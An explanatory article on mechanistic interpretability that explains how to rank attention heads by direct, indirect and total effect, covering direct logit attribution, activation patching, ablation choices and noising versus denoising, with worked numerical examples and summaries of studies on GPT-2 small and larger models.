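# Selecting causally important attention heads by direct and total effect

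## Attention heads, circuits and the three kinds of effect

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain, component by component, how a trained network arrives at those scores. Much of this research on transformers concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers used for much of their early work, has 144 attention heads, and the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla has 5,120.

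Researchers usually try to explain one behaviour at a time with a small set of components, called a circuit. They use two main measures to decide which heads matter for that behaviour. A head's direct effect is roughly what it adds directly to the score of the right answer. To measure its total effect, a researcher replaces the head's output, recomputes everything after it, and records how much the score changes. A head can have almost no direct effect but a large total effect if a later head depends on information it supplies.

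### What a head reads and what it writes

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". They named this task indirect object identification. The model has to predict which of the two names is not the subject of the last clause.

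The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. It then passes these vectors through twelve layers. Each layer holds twelve attention heads and one MLP, a feed-forward block that acts on each token position separately. Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the layer's heads + output of the layer's MLP

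The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel, because every layer reads from it and writes to it, and it does no processing of its own. A component's output stays in the sum unless a later component subtracts it.

An attention head computes its output at a position i, say the final "to", from the residual stream x_i at that position and the streams x_j at every position j up to and including i. It multiplies x_i by a matrix to get a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, and multiplies each x_j by another matrix to get a key, k_j = W_K x_j. The dot product of the query with each key gives a matching score, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights A_ij that add up to one. The head also computes a value for each position, v_j = W_V x_j,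 and sums the values using the attention weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. Finally, it multiplies r_i by an output matrix and adds the result, W_O r_i, to the residual stream at position i.

Queries and keys thus determine where a head takes information from, and values and the output matrix determine what it passes on. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two halves are separable. Wang and colleagues found three heads in the late layers of GPT-2 small that show the division clearly, and called them name mover heads. At the final position, these heads place on average 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, "Mary" in the example, and their output matrices raise the score of whichever name they attend to.

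Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot influence one another. A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that already contains the additions of earlier heads, and those additions can enter through its queries, keys or values. Additions that enter through queries or keys shift the later head's attention weights, while those that enter through values change the information that head moves. The name movers depend on the first kind of influence. Four earlier heads write vectors into the stream at "to" that enter the name movers' queries and reduce their attention on "John", which helps the model answer "Mary".

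After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector (by layer normalisation or a close variant) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on more than 100,000 generated sentences and measured a mean logit difference of 3.56. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. In a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Researchers like the measure because it cancels any effect that raises both logits equally, such as the effect of a component that only detects that some name should come next.

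### Circuits

One can draw a model as a graph whose nodes are heads, MLPs and embeddings, with an edge wherever one node's output enters another's computation. Wang and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Each head has an edge to everything after it because all later components read the residual stream, as Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note for Chinchilla in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. The full graph is therefore extremely dense, and a circuit claim is mainly a claim about how much of it one can leave out.

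The circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences contains 26 heads. In outline, one group of heads acts at the second "John" and marks the name as a repeat. The four heads that feed the name movers' queries carry this mark to the final position. The name movers, which are the only one of these groups to write the answer, then copy "Mary".

Two qualifications apply to any such claim. First, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define a behaviour by its input-output pairs on a specific dataset, and warn that an account that is accurate on one dataset may fail on another. They also point out that one computation can appear as many different graphs, depending on whether the nodes are neurons, heads or whole layers. The choice of nodes therefore affects what "direct" means. Second, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret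 activation patching*, observe that circuit studies typically test whether a set of components suffices for the behaviour, without claiming that it is the smallest such set.

### Total, direct and indirect effect

The vocabulary of effects comes from causal inference, where a causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first helps determine the second. An epidemiologist has to guess at this graph, but for a neural network the graph is the computation itself. In *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note that researchers know this graph down to the individual parameter and can set any variable in it to any value. An intervention, written do(Z = z′), sets a variable Z to a value z′ regardless of its inputs.

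Let Z be the output of one head, z its value on the Mary-and-John sentence, and z′ a replacement such as zero or the head's output on some unrelated sentence. Let M stand for all the other components and m for their values on the original sentence. Y is the logit difference. The definitions of McGrath and colleagues, who applied them to whole layers and to the logit of the likeliest token, carry over to heads:

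- Total effect: Y under do(Z = z′), minus the original Y. Every component after the head recomputes.
- Direct effect: Y under do(Z = z′, M = m), minus the original Y. All other components keep their original values, so the change can reach the output only along the arrow that runs there from the head.
- Indirect effect: Y under do(Z = z, M = m̃), minus the original Y. The head's own contribution stays as it was, while the later components take the values m̃ that they would have had after the replacement.

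The third definition above follows the diagram in *The Hydra Effect*, not the accompanying formula. In the diagram, only the head's own change spreads, by every route except the direct one. Read literally, the formula gives the other components the values they take on a different prompt, which would mix in changes unrelated to this head.

With that reading, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. The final vector is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so as long as the rescaling factor before the unembedding stays fixed, the logit difference is also a sum, Y = s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n, with one term per component. Replacing a head changes its own term and may change the terms of later components. The change in its own term is the direct effect, and the sum of the changes in the other terms is the indirect effect. In other causal graphs,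 the two effects may not add up to the total, because a variable and its mediators can interact at the output. In a transformer, they interact at the output only through the rescaling factor, which depends on the whole vector.

A head can have a direct effect only at the position where the model makes its prediction, since only attention moves information between positions. The heads that mark the second "John" as a repeat act four tokens before the end of the sentence, so their direct effect on the prediction is zero by construction, however much the rest of the circuit depends on them. More generally, McGrath and colleagues expect components at the end of a circuit to have high direct effects and components inside it to have high indirect effects. A head's direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the two could in theory cancel, giving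 a total effect of zero even for a head that writes strongly towards the answer.

Terms and signs vary somewhat between papers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use "average total effect" for the effect of swapping the entire input for another one, and divide by it to express how much of a behaviour a hypothesis explains. This is the total effect of the prompt, not of a head. Under the definitions above, replacing a helpful head gives a negative number, but many authors report the size of the fall, so that helpful heads have positive scores. The example below does the same.

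### An example with three heads

The numbers in the following example are invented. Three heads, A, B and C, act one after another at the final position, and each outputs a single number. The example has no MLPs or rescaling.

- A outputs a = 1.
- B reads A and outputs b = 3a.
- C reads B and outputs c = 1 + 0.4(3 − b).
- The logit difference is 0.2a + b + c.

On an undisturbed run, head B outputs b = 3 and head C outputs c = 1, so the logit difference is 0.2 + 3 + 1 = 4.2. If B outputs less than 3, C's output rises by 40% of the shortfall.

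A head's direct effect is the drop in the logit difference when we set its output to zero in the last formula and keep the other two outputs fixed. The drop is 0.2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C.

To find the total effects, we recompute the later heads after setting each head to zero. With a = 0, B has nothing to multiply and outputs 0, which raises C to 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2. The logit difference is then 0 + 0 + 2.2 = 2.2, a fall of 2.0. With b = 0, A still contributes 0.2 and C again rises to 2.2, so the logit difference is 2.4, a fall of 1.8. Nothing comes after C, so setting it to zero lowers the logit difference by exactly the 1 that it contributed.

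| Head | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.0 | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The top two heads by direct effect are B and C. Selecting them leaves out A, without which B outputs nothing. The top two by total effect are A and B, which leaves out C, a head that contributes nearly a quarter of the score.

A's total effect of 2.0 is the sum of its effects along three routes. The direct route to the output contributes 0.2, the route through B contributes 3, and the route through B and then C contributes −1.2, because C falls when B rises. A is an indirect head, since nine tenths of its total effect passes through later heads. B's total effect is smaller than its direct effect because C compensates for part of the loss when B is removed, as later components in real models sometimes do when a researcher removes a head.

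Heimersheim and Nanda call it mediation when one component affects the output through another, as A does through B. They call it amplification or calibration when one component affects the output directly and a second component reads the first and boosts or cancels its signal, as C does with B. They add that simply replacing one component at a time cannot distinguish these arrangements. For example, one cannot tell from the column of total effects (2.0, 1.8 and 1.0) that B writes most of the answer and A writes hardly any of it. Finding that out requires intervening on individual paths through the graph.

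### Two meanings of "direct"

The example's direct effects were unambiguous because it had no MLPs. In a full transformer, a head's output can reach the logits straight along the residual stream, through a later MLP, or through a later attention head. Researchers agree that the route through a later head is indirect, but some count the MLP route as direct and others as indirect, often without saying which convention they use.

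Under the strict convention, a direct effect excludes any effect through later components, including MLPs. *The Hydra Effect* defines it this way, holding all other variables at their original values. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, explain that a component can help by producing an intermediate result for later components to use or by boosting the correct next token itself, and that the direct effect captures only the boost. One can compute this strict direct effect from a head's output by a projection, called direct logit attribution, without running the model again. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) uses it as a first screen for heads that matter to a task.

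Wang and colleagues used the wider convention, in which a direct path can pass through the residual stream and MLPs but not through other attention heads. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they replaced its output with the one it gives on a sentence with three unrelated names, froze every other head at its original output, and let the MLPs and layer normalisations recompute. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) adopts the same rule and cites their study for it.

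Suppose the example also has an MLP after head C that reads A's output and adds 0.5a to the logit difference, which becomes 4.7. A's strict direct effect is still 0.2, but its MLP-inclusive direct effect is 0.7, because freezing B and C does not stop the MLP from responding to A. A's total effect is 2.5 under either convention. The choice of convention only determines whether the MLP's 0.5 counts as direct or indirect.

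With the rescaling held fixed, strict direct effects add up with the contributions of the MLPs and the embedding to give the whole logit difference. MLP-inclusive direct effects generally do not add up this way, because an MLP is non-linear and its response to two heads at once need not equal the sum of its responses to each. However, a researcher who wants a map of attention heads alone may reasonably treat the MLPs as part of the connections between heads. Wang and colleagues did this and left MLPs out of their circuit as objects of study. Their own checks suggest that the MLPs contribute to the task. GPT-2 small still performed it well when they removed any single MLP other than the first, but failed when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer together.

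How much the convention matters depends on where a model writes its answer. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) examined wrong plus and minus signs in mathematical solutions by five open models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. They projected each MLP's output onto the difference between the two signs and found that the push toward one sign came from late MLP layers, such as two of the last few of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers. No single attention head accounted for the push. In such a model, a late head could determine which sign those MLPs write and still have a strict direct effect of zero, while the procedure of Wang and colleagues would attribute to the head everything the MLPs wrote in response.

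## Reading a head's contribution from its output alone

Direct logit attribution gives the strict direct effect of every head from one ordinary run of the model, using only each head's output vector and the weights that turn the final vector into logits. Measuring total effects by replacement takes at least one further run per head. However, direct logit attribution is biased towards heads near the end of the model, and it can attribute an effect to a head whose output later components remove.

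### From a sum of outputs to a score per head

Let x be the residual stream at the final position after the last layer. GPT-2 then applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of x's entries, divides by their standard deviation ρ, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. We can subtract the mean from each component separately and multiply the gain into the unembedding vectors in advance. With u_Mary and u_John as the resulting unembedding vectors, and leaving aside a constant that belongs to no component,

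logit difference = x · (u_Mary − u_John) / ρ

Since x is the sum of the embedding and all head and MLP outputs at that position, the dot product splits into one term per component. For a head that wrote the vector c, the term is

score = c · (u_Mary − u_John) / ρ

Direct logit attribution holds ρ at its value on the original run, but ρ depends on the whole of x, so deleting a head's output can change it. Suppose that x · (u_Mary − u_John) is 35.6 and ρ is 10, giving a logit difference of 3.56, and that one head contributes 15 of the 35.6, giving it a score of 1.5. If deleting that head's output also lowered ρ to 9, the logit difference would be 20.6 / 9 = 2.29, a fall of 1.27 rather than 1.5. The normalisation would offset part of the loss, which is one source of self-repair.

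All heads share the same ρ on a given prompt, so ρ cannot change their order on that prompt. It does affect averages over prompts, because leaving it out gives more weight to prompts with large final vectors. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) leaves out both ρ and the gain, and treats the omission as roughly a rescaling at each step. However, the gain differs across dimensions, so leaving it out could in principle reorder the heads.

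The score is the direct effect of replacing the head's output with zero. Replacing it with the head's average output instead gives (c − c_mean) · (u_Mary − u_John) / ρ, which is zero for a head that writes the same vector on every prompt. *Direct logit attribution*, a short note by Wendler (2024), splits the logits into what a head writes and what all later computation writes, and calls these the direct and indirect effects. The causal definition of the indirect effect is narrower because it excludes what later layers would have written without the head.

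The scores can be negative, and they often cancel. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the logit of the predicted token among individual MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads in eighteen models. The contributions against the token came to a median of seven times the net. A component whose score looks large beside the final logit may therefore be one of many that offset each other.

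### What to compare the right answer with

A score needs a reference because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. The table shows four invented heads and their ratings under three versions of the score.

| What the head does | "Mary" alone | "Mary" minus vocabulary mean | "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to every token | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 2 to every first name | 2 | about 2 | 0 |
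| Adds 2 to "Mary" only | 2 | about 2 | 2 |
| Takes 2 from "John" only | 0 | about 0 | 2 |

Subtracting the vocabulary's average unembedding vector removes the first head's contribution, which has no effect on the probabilities. Oskin centres the scores this way, as do Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) in *Every Component is a Lookup*, who do so because adding the same constant to every logit leaves softmax unchanged. But the centred score does not distinguish a head that picks out "Mary" from one that promotes names in general, and it almost entirely misses a head that suppresses "John". The average also gives tokens that the model would never produce the same weight as the real rival. For the score to track small changes in the log-probability of "Mary", the average would have to weight each token by its current probability.

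The logit difference between two names has the opposite problem. It gives zero to the head that promotes all first names equally, although without such heads the model might not predict a name at all. It also depends on which wrong token the researcher picks.

For a multiple-choice question, one can take a head's contribution to the correct letter's logit and subtract its mean contribution over all the answer letters. With four options and A correct, the result is three quarters of the gap between A and the average of B, C and D. A head that makes the model answer with a letter by raising all four equally scores zero, and so does a head that only lowers B and raises C by the same amount. A ranking of heads by direct effect therefore always depends on which logits are compared.

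### Why late heads score highest

Heads that act at earlier tokens, such as those that mark the second "John" as a repeat, score exactly zero. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model favours two-digit endings above 32. Three first-layer heads in the paper's full circuit act at the token "32", where they help build the information that later heads carry to the end of the sentence. These heads would score zero with any choice of reference tokens.

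Heads that act at the final position can still score near zero. The four heads that steer the name movers away from "John" write vectors that serve as input to the name movers' query matrices, and those vectors need not point along u_Mary − u_John. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.04 in magnitude.

Other heads write information that later MLPs use. In the year sentences, several heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the final position to the start year and copy it forward. When Hanna and colleagues projected these heads' outputs onto the vocabulary, the highest-scoring token was the start year, which is a wrong answer. The last few MLPs turn this information into higher logits for later years. Agarwal and colleagues found a more extreme case when studying sign errors. Late heads in a Gemma model had a direct score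 of zero, yet removing them changed the lead of the written sign on one of the two problem types, because later MLPs responded to what the heads wrote. The change was modest. No single head in the study delivered as much as 7% of the MLPs' joint effect, and removing one never flipped the sign.

In the year circuit, the balance between direct and indirect effects also shifts quickly with depth. Hanna and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of three MLPs with those from a sentence whose start year ended in 01, and then replaced their contributions through later MLPs in the same way. The table gives the resulting falls in performance.

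| Component | Direct route | Through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 is in the last layer, so it can act only directly. For both heads and MLPs, the fewer components come after a given one, the fewer ways it has to act indirectly.

Early components may also write in directions that the unembedding does not read. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin examined pairs of components where one (the writer) supplies input to the other (the reader). With the writer's output interpreted through the unembedding and the reader's input in the coordinates of its own layer, the two were essentially uncorrelated (−0.02). With both in the reader's coordinates, the correlation was 0.28, a modest link that a projection onto output tokens misses.

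### Outputs that later components erase

A high score can mislead too, because a later component can read a head's output and write its negative. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers of eight heads each. For each component they measured how much of its output remained in the residual stream at later points, using the ratio

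(stream · output) / |output|²

The ratio is 1 when the head's output is fully present in the stream and 0 when the stream has no component in the output's direction. For L0H2, a first-layer head, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer and then fell to near 0 at the third layer's attention heads. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output and together removed a median of about 91% of it.

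To test whether these six heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output from the six heads' value inputs. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure depended on the heads receiving L0H2's output. Over 30 text samples, L0H2's contribution to the logit difference between the model's two likeliest tokens had a correlation of −0.70 with the erasure's contribution. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what L0H2 seemed to contribute.

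Janiak and colleagues then looked for tokens whose unembedding directions happened to match L0H2's output, and built prompts on which the model correctly predicts them. For example, the model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". L0H2 had a substantial score for "bottom" over "top", but the score barely changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with each of 300 unrelated texts. The same was true on three other prompts. The other top-scoring heads on these prompts lost much of their scores under the same test.

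The score is correct that L0H2 adds to the logit of "bottom", and the erasing heads subtract from that logit in separate terms of the same sum. But it would be wrong to infer that L0H2 helps the model choose "bottom" in this sentence. Measuring the head's output relative to its output on other texts, instead of to zero, removes this false positive, because L0H2 writes nearly the same amount in the "bottom" direction every time. Janiak and colleagues suggest averaging over prompts with different right answers and adding activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its value from another input and reruns the model.

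Their evidence comes from one head in one small model. Oskin's later measurements suggest that early outputs are vulnerable more generally, at least in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Direct logit attribution counts early and late outputs alike at full strength, but a vector that Oskin added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the final readout, while one added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths.

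### A check against path patching

Hanna and colleagues tested the frozen normalisation in the greater-than study. They had interpreted many components by projecting their outputs onto the vocabulary, and worried that layer normalisation might distort the results. They used path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes. On the direct route from a component to the logits, they replaced the component's output with its output on a sentence whose start year ended in 01, and recorded how the logit of every candidate year changed. They computed the logits with and without the patch using the model's real normalisation.

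For the three most important neurons of MLP 10, the two methods gave essentially the same pattern across start years and candidate years, differing only in magnitude. The methods also agreed for the top ten neurons, whether the researchers added up the neurons' separate effects or patched all ten together. The researchers report that the same holds for their projections of whole MLPs and attention heads, but their plots cover only the neurons.

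The readout agreed with path patching along the direct route, so freezing the normalisation did little harm to the readout on this task. This agreement is not evidence that the readout finds all the important components, because both methods exclude influence through later components.

### Scoring retrieval heads by what they write

Recent work uses the projection to select heads in much larger models. Gema and colleagues looked for retrieval heads, which bring information from earlier in a long text into the answer. Earlier detectors identify a retrieval head by checking whether it attends most strongly to the token that the model then produces. This works for literal copying, but would miss a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and promotes the name "Yuki" when the text connects the two.

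Their method, LOCOS, splits a head's score by source position. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so the contribution from position j to the logit of the answer token y is

φ_j = A_ij (W_O v_j) · u_y

LOCOS sums φ_j over the passage that holds the relevant fact, then subtracts the sum over the rest of the text, scaled down to the length of the passage. It averages the result over answer tokens and trials. The subtraction filters out heads that promote the answer equally wherever they attend.

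The researchers tested the method on six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. The task came from NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one fact in a long text and asks about it in different words. They disabled the top-ranked heads by replacing their queries with an average query, then used the ROUGE-L score to measure how much the models' answers overlapped with the correct ones.

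Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 when intact. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered its score to 0.000, while disabling 50 heads chosen by the best token-matching detector lowered it to 0.292. Disabling random heads made little difference. With 50 LOCOS heads disabled, five of the six models fell to near zero, and Qwen3-32B fell to 0.077. Performance on simple arithmetic and on recall of facts from training stayed near normal.

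Part of this advantage came from comparing the passage with the rest of the text. A control made the same comparison using only attention weights, and disabling the heads it selected lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148. On Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads selected by the control did more damage than disabling 20 selected by LOCOS (0.118 against 0.369). Including the heads' outputs made the selection more reliable across models, but did not improve it on every one.

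The test is arguably circular, since removing heads that push towards the answer must lower its logit. Gema and colleagues therefore disabled the heads with the most negative scores as a control, and performance stayed near normal. They describe these heads as supporting the answer mainly from elsewhere in the text. But a head can also score negatively by writing against the answer while attending to the relevant passage, so the control only partly answers the objection.

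LOCOS scores agree poorly with a ranking by activation patching. The two top-ten lists shared two heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. Both methods placed most of their top heads in the upper layers, which suggests that the concentration there is not purely a product of the projection. On Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also selected several heads in the first layer that patching did not. Later components may cancel what these heads write, or parallel routes may compensate when a single head is patched, but the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

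Gema and colleagues conclude that the selected heads matter as a group but are not necessarily essential individually. Their ablations compare LOCOS with random heads and attention-based detectors but not with patching, so we don't know whether ablating the heads that patching ranks highest would do more damage. Patching takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as LOCOS on these models.

### Choosing heads to steer

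Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, use the projection to choose which heads to steer. They add a fixed vector to the outputs of a few heads to improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. For each head, they take the difference between its average activations on questions the model answers correctly and incorrectly, scale it to the head's normal variation, and multiply it by the output matrix. This gives δ, the vector that steering would add to the residual stream.

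They also compare how often each token comes first in correct and in incorrect answers. Multiplying the difference in frequencies, Δp, by the transposed unembedding matrix gives a target direction u, and a head's score is u · δ. COMPASS thus applies the logic of direct logit attribution to a vector the researchers plan to inject, rather than to the head's normal output. A high score identifies a good head to steer, though the unsteered model may not rely on it.

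Dutta and colleagues found that the scores rank heads reliably within a layer but not across layers, because the scores leave out what later layers do to the added vector. The researchers therefore chose eight heads from a narrow band of final layers. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when the prompt asks for a direct answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma4-12B |
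|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.8% | 76.2% | 49.4% |
| Heads that best predict correctness | 73.8% | 71.9% | 22.3% |
| Fractional Reasoning (steers every layer) | 79.9% | 88.3% | 65.4% |
| COMPASS | 83.7% | 89.8% | 88.0% |

The heads in the second row received the same kind of vector as those in COMPASS, so the gap between the two comes largely from which heads the researchers steered. A stricter comparison kept the layers and steering strength fixed. On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.8% without steering, 41.1% when steering eight random heads from the same layers, and 45.0% when steering the heads COMPASS selected. The choice of heads within those layers therefore made a difference of about four points in that test.

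Correct answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. The target direction therefore largely separates working through a problem from stating a result immediately. Consistent with this, the steered models wrote longer answers. For Llama, the best band in the layer comparison was the last layer alone, where there is only one MLP between a head and the logits.

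## Replacing a head's output and rerunning the model

Activation patching measures a head's total effect relative to a second prompt. It replaces the head's output with its output on that prompt, then recomputes everything after the head.

### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model. On the Mary-and-John task, with invented numbers, they go as follows:

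1. Clean run: run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and store the output of every head. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3.5.
2. Corrupted run: change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". The logit difference is now −3.5.
3. Patched run: run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with its stored clean value. Every later component recomputes. The logit difference comes out at −1.4.

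The third run is then repeated for each of the other heads. The usual score divides the change by the gap between the first two runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here the score is (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.3. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Heads that push the model away from the right answer have negative scores.

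Intermediate scores need careful interpretation, because a patch that merely stopped the model from telling the two names apart would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also looking at the two logits separately.

The second prompt determines what the scores can detect. The next word in both sentences above should be a name, so a head that only signals this has nearly the same output in both and scores near zero. With this corruption, Zhang and Nanda detected three of the four heads that steer the name movers in GPT-2 small, but only one of the three name movers. They counted a head as detected if its score was two standard deviations from the mean. When they instead replaced "Mary" and the first "John" with random names, almost every variant of the method detected all three name movers. They suggest that the first corruption traces which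 name or position is the indirect object, while the second traces where the model processes the names.

The choice of output measure also affects which heads stand out. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the right name's logit. Both stood out when measured by logit difference, but only one did when measured by the probability of the right name. That probability averaged 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Patching the other head lowered it by 0.022, which was less than the fall of about 0.027 needed for detection.

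### What to put in the head's place

Researchers also replace a head's output with zero or with an average. Suppose a head writes 4 in some direction on every prompt, plus 1 when the answer is "Mary" and minus 1 when it is "John", and the two answers are equally common. The head then writes 5 when the answer is "Mary".

| Replacement | Value inserted | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −5 | Nothing the head wrote |
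| Mean ablation | 4 | −1 | What the head writes on average |
| Resample ablation, from the John prompt | 3 | −2 | What the two prompts share, plus a signal for "John" |

Zero ablation removes the constant 4 along with the information about the name, and later components may have come to rely on that constant during training. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. That study used zero ablation for its main experiments and repeated them with mean ablation as a check. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both methods while cutting models down to the components a task needs. The reduced model had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation. The paper's explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component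 can give relevant later components inputs unlike any they normally receive.

Mean ablation keeps whatever the averaged prompts have in common, so the choice of prompts matters. Averaging over sentences with the same grammar but different names removes the names and keeps the grammar. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate mean for each token position over 20,000 samples. However, the average may be a vector the head never writes, just as the head in the table never writes 4. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that both zero and mean values take a model too far from activations that can occur.

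Resample ablation avoids this problem by inserting an output that the head produced on another prompt, but this also inserts information from that prompt. In the table, it has twice the effect of mean ablation because it adds evidence for "John" as well as removing evidence for "Mary". Scores from different kinds of ablation are therefore not on a common scale. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes replacing the head's output with the constant that minimises the model's loss, so that less of the measured damage comes from a badly chosen replacement.

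Some early studies corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens instead of changing the words. Zhang and Nanda found signs that this disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean sentences, the name movers placed 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. With noise on the second "John", they placed 0.26 and 0.21 on the two names. Restoring the clean outputs of the heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only about half after noise. With noise, a first-layer head that helps with the task also received a negative score on some measures. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words wherever possible.

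### Noising and denoising

The three runs above put a clean value into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run and corresponds to the total effect as defined earlier. Denoising measures the same kind of effect, but starting from the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether the activation is sufficient to restore that behaviour.

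If every component responded linearly, as in the earlier example with heads A, B and C, the direction would make no difference. Suppose a corrupted prompt in that example changes A's output from 1 to 0, which lowers the logit difference from 4.2 to 2.2. In both directions, A accounts for 2.0 of that gap, B for 1.8 and C for −1.2. C's effect was +1.0 when the replacement was zero, but it is negative here because C writes more on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one.

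This symmetry does not hold when components interact non-linearly. For example, two heads, P and Q, might each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A later head, R, reads both outputs and is the only one of the three that affects the answer directly. In an AND pair, R outputs 1 only if both P and Q do, while in an OR pair it outputs 1 if at least one of them does.

| Intervention on P alone | AND pair | OR pair |
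|---|---|---|
| Noising | R falls from 1 to 0 | R stays at 1 |
| Denoising | R stays at 0 | R rises from 0 to 1 |

The results for Q are the same, so noising finds both heads of an AND pair and neither head of an OR pair, while denoising does the opposite. Both procedures find R. Heimersheim and Nanda's example of AND is a head that depends on an earlier head, and their example of OR is a set of redundant heads. Some heads become active only when another is disrupted, which is a form of self-repair. *HydraHead* (2026), a study of specialisation among attention heads, warns that knocking out one head at a time underestimates the importance of heads with such backups.

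Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third case, the ADDER, in which R's output is the sum of its inputs. Noising and denoising each find all the inputs to an ADDER. The paper proposes running both and comparing the results. Connections found only by noising belong to ANDs, those found only by denoising belong to ORs, and those found by both belong to ADDERs. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. If one keeps more connections than the other, some ADDER inputs are misclassified as inputs to ANDs or ORs.

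The distinction matters in practice because, as Chen and colleagues point out, most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. A circuit that includes only one head of an OR pair can still reproduce the model's behaviour, but it doesn't fully explain how the model does the task, because the other head still works when the circuit is removed. In their experiments, ORs typically joined backup routes for the same function, while ANDs often joined routes for different functions that were all needed.

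### Why denoising finds a cross-section

Denoising has another blind spot, caused by the order of computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words.

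Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Of the internal components, denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel", but the word at the second position is still wrong, so the neuron doesn't respond. Restoring the neuron's output is enough by itself, because the stored value comes from a run with the head and both words intact, so it already includes the head's effect.

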